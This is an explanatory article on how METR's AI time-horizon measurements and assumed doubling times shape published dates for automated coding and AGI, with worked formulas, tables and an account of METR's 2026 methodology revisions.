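# How doubling-time assumptions shifted published AGI and superhuman-coder dates

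## Time horizons, doubling times and the milestones that forecasters date

Forecasts of advanced AI often predict the year in which AI systems will write all of an AI company's software, or match human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Since 2025, many of these dates have come from extending one trend, the growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures that length and calls it the time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has based some of the best-known forecasts on METR's measurements, beginning with those behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers in 2027.

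To extend the trend to a date, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a current doubling time, a view on whether later doublings will take more or less time, and a guess at how long a horizon the milestone requires. The starting horizon can be measured fairly directly. The other three inputs require progressively more judgement, and changing them can move the date by years.

### How METR measures a time horizon

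*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. The researchers assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. A mid-length task, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. They estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no such times.

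Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, inside software that let it run commands and see the results. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and for each model the researchers fitted a curve to that decline:

P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length in human time, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, and it equals h/4^(1/β).

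Kwa and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The ratio of roughly four implies a β of about 1, and on the same curve the model should complete about one in five tasks that take a person just under four hours. A horizon is of little use without its success rate, because a forecaster who starts from the 80% figure starts two doublings further back than one who starts from the 50% figure.

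The choice of success threshold affects the doubling time much less than the horizon's length. In the later version of Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, yet the two double at nearly the same rate. They are not independent measurements, though, because both come from the same curve, which two numbers determine. As one of the paper's main authors pointed out in a January note (METR, 2026), a model that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

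A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a person, though people often misread it as the time an AI system can run unattended. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. According to METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

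The human in the comparison is also a newcomer. When METR gave contractors some repairs to its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. The January note put horizons for tasks that involve looking at and operating a computer screen at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In measuring task length, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them among themselves. A month-long task is a month of work in which the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

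Individual horizon estimates are imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which spans about three and a half doublings. Much of that error is common to all models, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one point on it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a one-month horizon is about ten times longer than that.

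### Working time

Task lengths given in months or years measure working time rather than calendar time. In *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) count 40 hours to a work-week and 2,000 to a work-year. METR's work-month of 167 hours is a twelfth of that year. Four 40-hour weeks would give 160 hours, but the difference is too small to matter here. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, uses the same units when it extends METR's trend.

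| Length of task | Working hours | Doublings from a one-hour horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workday | 8 | 3.0 |
| Work-week | 40 | 5.3 |
| Work-month | 167 | 7.4 |
| Work-year | 2,000 | 11.0 |

Time horizons are measured in working hours, while doubling times are always measured in calendar time. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so a reader who takes a "one-month horizon" to mean a calendar month adds just over two doublings to the growth needed to reach it.

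### Constant, shrinking and lengthening doubling times

If every doubling takes the same amount of time, growth is exponential and the trend is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. METR's projections assume this, with a long-run doubling time of about seven months. The line bends upwards if each doubling takes less time than the last (superexponential growth) and downwards if each takes more (subexponential growth).

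A single number, the growth factor d, can describe the shape. It is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic make each doubling 10% shorter in their superexponential case (d = 0.9) and 10% longer in their subexponential case (d = 1.1). Starting from six months, the first gives doublings of 6, 5.4 and 4.9 months, and the second gives 6, 6.6 and 7.3. The differences are small over three doublings, but METR warned in its January note that a parameter of this kind in the AI Futures Project's later model can by itself shift the forecast arrival of fully automated coding between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

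Doubling times might shorten because each doubling is easier to achieve once a system can already do long tasks. Going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may take new skills in planning and in recovering from mistakes, while a system that can keep a month-long project on course may need little more to manage two months. Kwa and colleagues describe the extreme case, an AI that could do everything human experts do, however long it takes them. Its time horizon would be infinite, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches, so the trend would have to steepen before such a system arrived. The argument doesn't establish when the steepening would start or how strong it would be.

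Doubling times could also shrink because AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling needs a fixed amount of research, it will take fewer months as AI systems do more of the work. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reach tens of hours.

The trend may instead shift once to a steeper slope. METR's data for 2024 and early 2025 rose faster than the long-run trend, perhaps because companies had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. A forecaster who believes the new pace will last uses a shorter current doubling time and leaves d at 1. This shortens the remaining wait by a fixed proportion, whereas doubling times that keep shrinking save more time with each step. Kwa and colleagues also allowed that the faster growth might be a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow again.

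Lifland and Jurkovic choose among exponential, superexponential and subexponential growth before they add any speedup from AI doing research. A simulation labelled "exponential" in their model can therefore still have doublings that take less and less calendar time. The model may also include factors that lengthen the doublings, such as slower growth in computing power.

Successive doublings in the human time a task takes need not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the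 apparent speed of past growth may therefore reflect which part of the scale the models were crossing, which makes it harder to infer a change of pace from the chart.

### What the dates are dates of

METR projects its trend to a one-month horizon, defined as 50% success on software tasks of 167 working hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this length partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could beat most experts given a month of work would be able to write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. They also noted that new employees begin to produce economic value after about a month. They cautioned that a one-month horizon on software tasks is narrower than general ability at month-long work. The advantage of this milestone is that forecasters can date it by extending a fitted line, without further assumptions about what a milestone requires.

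The superhuman coder (SC), the milestone in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, is much harder to reach. It is an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing budget. Coding here includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones are worth running. To predict when the SC will arrive, a forecaster has to estimate the time horizon such a system would need (the required horizon), then add time for it to become fast enough and use little enough compute.

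AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with a lower bar, the automated coder (AC), an AI that can take over the work of a company's entire coding staff. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a plainer test, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AC definition drops the SC's requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. Other things equal, a forecaster's AC date should be earlier than their SC date, so comparing an old SC date with a new AC date understates how much later the forecast has moved.

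The later model's closest equivalent to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model places the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good research directions and learning from experiments, between the AC and TED-AI.

Most of the published dates that rest on time horizons are for coding, and the AGI dates are derived from them. In April 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote both the 2025 and the later forecasts, reached his AGI median by adding a year to his superhuman coder median. The later model explicitly covers what happens after coding is automated, but the AI Futures Project describes its milestones for general ability as "calculated very roughly". Doubling-time assumptions affect the AGI date only through the coding date, and the time between the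 two depends on how quickly automated coding leads to better AI.

### Which date a forecaster is quoting

These models have uncertain inputs, so forecasters run them thousands of times with different sampled values and get a spread of arrival dates. The modal year is the year in which the most simulations reach the milestone. The model median is the date by which half the simulations have reached it. The overall median, which the AI Futures Project calls "all-things-considered", is the forecaster's own 50% date after allowing for the model's errors and omissions. The project's website also shows the result of a single run with every input at its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of all the runs.

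The distribution of arrival dates has a long late tail, which makes the median later than the mode. Lifland's first time-horizon model had a modal year of 2026 and a median of August 2027, while his overall median for the same milestone, given in the same month, was 2030.

The year in which a scenario is set can differ from a forecaster's median, since a story needs one date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had an AGI median of 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. By February 2025 he had moved it to 2028, but the scenario kept the 2027 date. Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors had tried to depict the timeline they thought most likely, but he left open whether that meant the median or the mode.

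AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* that covered the group's new model after its release at the end of 2025. The articles compared the old modal year with the new model's output with median inputs, so part of the delay they reported was only a change of statistic. They also took the website's default output for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's own AGI median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

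## How a small change per doubling moves a date by years

To turn the time-horizon trend into a date, a forecaster first counts the doublings between the horizon AI systems have now and the horizon the milestone requires:

n = log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

For example, going from 15 minutes to 2 hours is an eightfold increase, or n = 3 doublings. If each doubling takes T months, the wait is nT months.

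With a growth factor d, the first doubling takes T months, the second dT, the third d²T, and so on. The wait W is the sum of these:

W = T + dT + d²T + … + dⁿ⁻¹T

Multiplying both sides by d and subtracting the result from the original cancels every term except the first and the last. That leaves (1 − d)W = T(1 − dⁿ), so

W = T(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is exactly 1, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and nT applies instead. The formula also works when n isn't a whole number, giving a smooth curve through the values at whole doublings.

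### A worked example

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months as of March 2025. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 10 work-years (20,000 hours), which is 16.3 doublings from 15 minutes. Jurkovic's was 1.5 work-months (240 hours, at their 160 hours per month), which is 9.9 doublings. Each simulation used a growth factor of 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

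The table gives the wait for those three values and some in between. The dates come from arithmetic on the inputs, not from published forecasts. They exclude both any speedup from AI doing research and the few months that Lifland and Jurkovic add for making the system fast and cheap enough.

| Growth factor d | Wait for 1.5 work-months (9.9 doublings) | Year | Wait for 10 work-years (16.3 doublings) | Year |
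| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 29 months | 2027 | 37 months | 2028 |
| 0.95 | 36 months | 2028 | 51 months | 2029 |
| 0.99 | 43 months | 2028 | 68 months | 2030 |
| 1.00 | 45 months | 2028 | 73 months | 2031 |
| 1.01 | 47 months | 2029 | 79 months | 2031 |
| 1.05 | 56 months | 2029 | 109 months | 2034 |
| 1.10 | 71 months | 2031 | 168 months | 2039 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the 10-year horizon is reached in 2028 instead of 2031, and if each takes 10% more, it is reached in 2039. Those dates are almost 11 years apart, compared with about three and a half years for the 1.5-month horizon with the same starting horizon, current doubling time and growth factors.

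The current doubling time is uncertain too. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval for it ran from 2.5 to 9 months. If the doubling time stays constant, that range puts the 10-year horizon anywhere from 2028 to 2037, a spread of about nine years, which is somewhat less than the spread from varying d. For the 1.5-month horizon, the same range gives a spread of more than five years, which is more than the spread from varying d. Uncertainty about the current doubling time therefore matters most when forecasting month-long tasks, but for milestones that require years-long tasks, uncertainty about whether that pace will change matters at least as much.

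### Why the effect grows with the number of doublings

A 10% change per doubling makes little difference to the first few doublings, but each change carries over to every later one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes 1.7 months when d is 0.9 and 10.6 months when d is 1.1. The sixteenth takes about four weeks in the first case and almost 19 months in the second. A long forecast therefore includes many doublings that are much shorter or longer than the first.

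For small changes there is a simple rule. Suppose each doubling is shorter than the last by a small fraction, 1 − d. The second doubling then saves about (1 − d)T, the third about twice that, and the nth about n − 1 times that. Adding up 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) gives n(n − 1)/2, so

shift in the date ≈ (1 − d) · T · n(n − 1)/2

The shift in the date grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings left. Reaching 10 work-years takes about 1.6 times as many doublings as reaching 1.5 work-months, but a 1% change per doubling moves the date nearly three times as far (5.3 months instead of 1.9).

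Changing T has a weaker effect because it changes every doubling by the same proportion. If the current doubling time is 1% shorter, a constant-doubling forecast is also 1% shorter. A 1% change per doubling moves the date about (n − 1)/2 times as far as a 1% change in T, which is 7.6 times as far at 16.3 doublings and 4.5 times as far at 9.9. At 16.3 doublings, setting d to 0.9 shortens the forecast about as much as halving the current doubling time and holding it constant.

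The rule is accurate for changes of 1% but poor for changes of 10%. For the 10-year horizon, it predicts a shift of 56 months in either direction, but the exact formula gives 36 months earlier for d = 0.9 and 94 months later for d = 1.1. The shifts differ because shrinking doublings leave less and less time to cut, while lengthening doublings can add time without limit. Uncertainty about d that is symmetric around 1 therefore skews the dates late, which is one source of the long late tail in these forecasts. For example, giving equal weight to 0.9 and 1.1 produces an average wait of 102 months, compared with 73 months for constant doublings.

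The term "superexponential" covers assumptions with very different consequences. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland gave d = 0.99 as a case that technically qualifies but has too few doublings to compound. In the table, it brings the 10-year horizon forward by only five months. Readers can therefore infer little about a forecaster's date from an expectation of faster-than-exponential growth unless the forecaster also gives d.

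### When the time horizon becomes infinite

If d is below 1, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In the formula for W, dⁿ approaches zero as n grows, and the wait approaches

T/(1 − d)

For T = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, which from March 2025 means December 2028. Each doubling takes a tenth of the time remaining before the limit, so about eight of the 45 months are left after the 16.3 doublings to a 10-year horizon.

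The horizon can also be written as a function of the time t since the start:

horizon = present horizon × (1 − (1 − d)t/T)^(ln 2/ln d)

With these inputs, the horizon is 10 work-years after 37 months, about 240 work-years after 40 months, and over nine million work-years after 44 months. The formula no longer gives a meaningful number beyond 45 months.

The limit does not depend on the present horizon or the required one. If a forecaster assumes a T of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, every milestone that can be expressed as a time horizon must arrive before the end of 2028, however demanding it is. Lifland's median for the required horizon was 83 times Jurkovic's. With constant doubling times, that difference moves the date by 29 months. With d = 0.9 it moves the date by eight months, and with d = 1.1 by 97.

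Lifland was also very unsure of his own figure for the required horizon, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. With constant doubling times, the dates for reaching those two horizons are more than five years apart, but with d = 0.9 they are only 13 months apart. Shrinking doubling times make the forecast much less sensitive to one of its most doubtful inputs, so the date looks firmer even though nobody has learned more about what the milestone requires.

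AXRP host Daniel Filan suggested to Lifland that close to the limit, the required horizon hardly matters, because multiplying it by a thousand would add only seconds. Lifland partly agreed, saying it depended on how strong the superexponential growth is. In the example here, raising the required horizon from 10 work-years to 10,000 adds 45 months with a constant doubling time, 36 months with d = 0.99 and five months with d = 0.9. Even with d = 0.9, a horizon of 10 work-years is far enough from the limit that the choice of required horizon still matters.

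The limit is very sensitive to d. Halving the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks doubles the limit, so d = 0.95 gives 90 months and d = 0.99 gives 450, or more than 37 years. The *AI 2027* website illustrated the scenario with a curve that was meant to make each doubling 15% shorter, while the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland later wrote in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that the curve was a simplified version of the model, and that the larger figure can be seen as a crude allowance for AI speeding up research. With the inputs used here, going from 10% to 15% moves the limit from 45 months to 30 and the 10-year horizon from spring 2028 to mid-2027.

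These waits are in calendar months only if AI progress keeps a steady pace. Lifland told AXRP that the AI Futures Project generally ties horizon growth to the inputs to AI development, because those inputs may not keep growing at the same rate. Companies can't keep expanding their computing power and research staff at the current pace. If the inputs grow more slowly, the 45 months of progress will take more than 45 calendar months. There is still a limit as long as the inputs eventually reach the level required, but its date is later.

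### Whether the starting horizon should matter

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that changing the present horizon, while keeping the same current doubling time and growth factor, doesn't move the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. The model would predict much the same future if today's systems could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks.

Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds almost 36 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, they delay the 10-year horizon by more than 13 years. If each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before (d = 0.9), they delay it by eight months, because the formula in effect adds them at the end of the sequence, where each doubling takes a few weeks or less.

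In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland answered that the example lowers the starting horizon but should also lengthen the current doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, less capable systems should take longer per doubling. He recommended shifting the whole curve to the right, so that the systems that start lower would take 4.5 months per doubling only once they had reached a 15-minute horizon.

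He found the point easier to see by imagining a forecast made when AI systems had a 100-year horizon. If growth really is superexponential, the forecaster would observe a much shorter doubling time than today's. It would make no sense to lower the horizon to 15 minutes and keep that short doubling time.

In the notation above, lowering the starting horizon by m doublings means replacing T with T/dᵐ. Without this replacement, starting at 7.5 minutes instead of 15 adds 0.8 months to the wait for a 10-year horizon. With it, the wait grows by 5 months, because the extra doubling comes first, when doublings are slowest. For the 15-nanosecond start, the current doubling time would have to be more than 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 159 years. With the replacement, the starting horizon matters far more than it does with constant doublings.

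This answers the nanosecond example well, and the history it implies is not absurd. If we run the shifted curve backwards from 15 minutes with d = 0.9, the previous eight doublings took an average of 7.4 months each, close to the METR figure of about 7.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic cite for 80% horizons over 2019–2025. The match is only weak evidence for d = 0.9, because a single switch from a slow constant pace to a faster one could give the same average.

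The shift is also the wrong correction for some changes to the starting horizon. Suppose METR had timed its tasks with people who already knew the code, and every task had taken a fifth as long. Every model's horizon would also be a fifth as long. The models would be just as capable and the measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so there would be no reason to lengthen it. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite should not change, and in the unshifted formula it doesn't. Whether a lower starting horizon calls for a longer doubling time depends on why it is lower. Part of METR's measurement error is shared across models in this way.

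The April 2025 model treated the present horizon and the current doubling time as separate inputs, so changing one did not adjust the other, and users had to know to make the correction themselves. In a note added in May, Lifland wrote that anyone who greatly lowered the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth at that horizon. He changed the model so that this probability rises as horizons lengthen. But by default the schedule of probabilities began at the current horizon, so a user who wanted to start lower still had to extend it by hand.

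A constant d treats all doublings alike, but Lifland's reasoning depends on task length. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he gives his intuition that doublings start to get substantially shorter at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. He estimated how hard doublings are at different lengths without checking what his answers would imply for the model. Comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks implied a d of about 0.93, while comparing a few weeks with a few years implied about 0.7. He concluded that the formula is too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but none of the other functions he tried fitted better and was similarly simple.

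If the worked example uses his two estimates instead of 0.9, so that d is 0.93 up to a one-week horizon and 0.7 after that, the 10-year horizon arrives after 35 months instead of 37. But the shape of the curve is quite different. The horizon takes 26 months to reach one week, then less than nine more to reach 10 years. A forecaster watching the trend would see only mild acceleration for the first two years, so a record that looked close to exponential would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

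Lifland's reply explains why a less capable starting point should delay the milestone, but the date still depends mostly on T and d. METR's data give a range for T but constrain d much less, and changing d from 0.85 to 0.95 moves the limit from September 2027 to September 2032. In the AI Futures Project's later model, this parameter alone can still move the date by about two decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that time horizon is probably too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value, and that measuring more directly how far AI speeds up research should give much tighter estimates.

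## METR's projections for month-long tasks

METR's own projection keeps d at 1, so the date of a one-month horizon depends only on the current height and slope of the straight line through past measurements.

### The March 2025 projection

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted that line to about a dozen frontier models, plotting the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date. The models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019 with a horizon of about two seconds, to the most recent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. It reaches 167 hours in late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031.

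Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon instead of from the trend line gives a somewhat earlier date, mid-2029. Reaching 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.3 years at 212 days each. The date is earlier because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the trend line, and projecting from it means assuming that its lead will last rather than treating the lead as noise, as extending the line does.

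To build the interval, the researchers used bootstrapping, which tests how much the date would change with slightly different data. They drew task families at random, allowing repeats, then drew tasks within each family and attempts at each task. They then recalculated every model's horizon, refitted the line and noted when it reached 167 hours. They repeated this 10,000 times. They also varied which models they included, tried ten combinations of weighting and curve-fitting settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor that reflected how much people's times differ. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the results. Most of the spread came from the limited number of tasks and from chance in individual attempts.

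All of those altered lines are straight, so the interval measures how precisely past data determine a constant doubling time. It would be no wider if the researchers had thought the pace was very likely to change. Kwa and colleagues said the interval leaves out the sources of most of their uncertainty, which were possible changes in the trend and whether results on test tasks carry over to real work.

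The revised version of the paper adds OpenAI's o3, which has a horizon of 110 minutes. In this version, Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days (166 to 240) and a central date of mid-2029. The new interval for that date starts in mid-2028, but the paper ends it in mid-2031 in the introduction and in mid-2030 in the discussion. The earlier end fits better with the paper's statement that the interval is about two years wide. The doubling time is five days shorter than before, which over 7.4 doublings brings the date forward by only about a month, so most of the change from late to mid-2029 presumably comes from the trend line being higher.

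The researchers considered more flexible curves, including one that can rise faster than an exponential. They rejected these because the straight line already explained at least 96% of the variation with two parameters, and with 12 models a third or fourth parameter would probably have fitted noise. That is a good reason to choose the simplest curve, but it is weak evidence that the doubling time will stay constant for another seven doublings.

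### Errors in level and errors in slope

Suppose METR's tasks make every model look better than it is, so that all the measured horizons are too long by a factor k. The true line then runs parallel to the measured one but lower, and the milestone arrives later by

delay = T · log₂ k

In this formula, the delay does not depend on n, the number of doublings still to come. If the horizons are ten times too long, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at 212 days each, whether the target is a work-week, a work-month or a work-year. The projected date would move from late 2029 to late 2031. This is why Kwa and colleagues could write that, even with a tenfold error, in under a decade AI systems would be completing many tasks that take days or weeks.

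An error in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so its effect grows with the number of doublings left. If doublings take 10% longer than the 212 days measured, a one-month horizon arrives five months later and a one-year horizon almost eight months later. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, eight doublings short of a work-month. At 218 days per doubling, reaching a work-month takes 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8.

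The choice of years to fit therefore matters more than a large measurement error. When the researchers fit only models from 2024 and early 2025, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028, about two years before the central date of the full fit. In the revised version, it fell in late 2026 and 2027. The researchers had much less confidence in this result, which rested on six models in the first version and seven in the revision.

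The distinction holds only when the error is the same for all models. An error that affects weak and strong models differently changes the slope of the trend line. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes and other changes from open-source software projects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days there, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

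The likely cause was the benchmark's time estimates, which annotators made by imagining an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR paid contractors without that preparation to do four tasks from the shortest category, estimated at under 15 minutes each. The contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The analysis had assumed about four minutes for such tasks, so it greatly understated what a model had achieved by completing them.

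The mistake about how long easy tasks take mattered most for weaker models, whose successes were mostly on easy tasks. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had 39 minutes and 51 minutes. Both models are from 2024, and from the first to the second the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The mistake had more than doubled the apparent rate of progress.

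Requiring 80% success acts like a level error. It makes horizons about five times shorter, which delays the one-month milestone by about 16 months. Messier tasks also seem to lower the level without changing the slope. The researchers scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as limited resources, changing surroundings and irreversible mistakes. Models did worse on tasks with more of these features, but on tasks under an hour, their success rate rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the less messy half.

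That result covers only a narrow range of messiness. The average task had about three of the 16 messiness features and none had more than eight, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Their data are consistent with equal progress on very clean and slightly messy software tasks, but don't cover the kind of work that makes a month-long project hard to delegate.

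### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its original estimates with a new series, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. It kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take almost exactly five more doublings. The last two columns of the table show when those doublings would end. These dates are calculated from METR's figures and are not METR's own forecasts.

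| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | 167 hours, from 320 minutes | From 729 or 170 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | mid-2028 | December 2027 or January 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 | April 2027 or January 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 | October 2026 or April 2027 |

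The choice of starting year shifts the projected date for month-long tasks by almost 18 months, even with only five doublings left. At 131 days per doubling, going from one end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon to the other shifts the date by nine months.

Time horizons since 2023 have doubled every 131 days on METR's new tasks, compared with 165 days on the original tasks for mostly the same models. Much of the difference comes from the change of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. This increased the estimated number of doublings between the first GPT-4, in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 5.7 to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. In a projection from Claude Opus 4.5, using 131 days instead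 of 165 brings a one-month horizon forward by almost six months.

The figure since 2019 barely changed, partly because its oldest points are the same in both series. With six years of data, it is the least noisy of the three, but it averages over a period in which the pace may have changed. METR noticed that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well. Its January note put growth since the original paper at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months. METR also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

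Horizons grew faster in 2025 than METR's March 2025 central projection implied, and by the end of the year they were above it. That projection, which doubles every 212 days and reaches 167 hours in late 2029, puts the horizon at roughly an hour and a half in November 2025. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at more than five hours, and even the bottom of its interval is close to three. If horizons went back to doubling every 196 days, the one-month horizon would still arrive in mid-2028, more than a year before the original central date, because the gains of 2025 would remain.

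It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. Models from 2023 and early 2024 had horizons of only a few minutes, so both shorter doubling times include the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. The five doublings to a work-month are all beyond that range, which is a reason to expect them to take longer than the recent average.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. As METR (2026) explained in a post later that month, the fitting procedure had included a penalty for steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For strong models the flatter curve crossed the 50% mark at a longer task length than it should have, and for weak models at a shorter one. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

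The effect on the projections is small. If Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute estimate fell by the full 20%, to 256 minutes, the milestone would come a third of a doubling later, or one to two months. The slope also changes slightly, because the correction reduced the newest estimates most.

METR also tested how other reasonable choices would have changed its figures, mainly using Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026 and had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In the most surprising test, METR replaced the model's occasional failures on tasks that take people under 15 minutes with successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. To fit failures on easy tasks, the curve has to slope gently, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could drop more steeply. This improvement in the data lowered the estimate because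 there were too few long tasks to constrain that end of the curve.

Other changes had effects of similar size:

- Different curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and raised 80% horizons by as much as 100%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
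- Allowing for errors in the task lengths might reduce the newest horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR will tend to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest listed times, so a model that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it has done.

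None of this moves the date of a one-month horizon much. Starting from seven hours instead of 12 delays it by about three-quarters of a doubling, or two to five months depending on the doubling time. METR considers task selection a bigger source of error than any choice in the analysis, and says it often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction.

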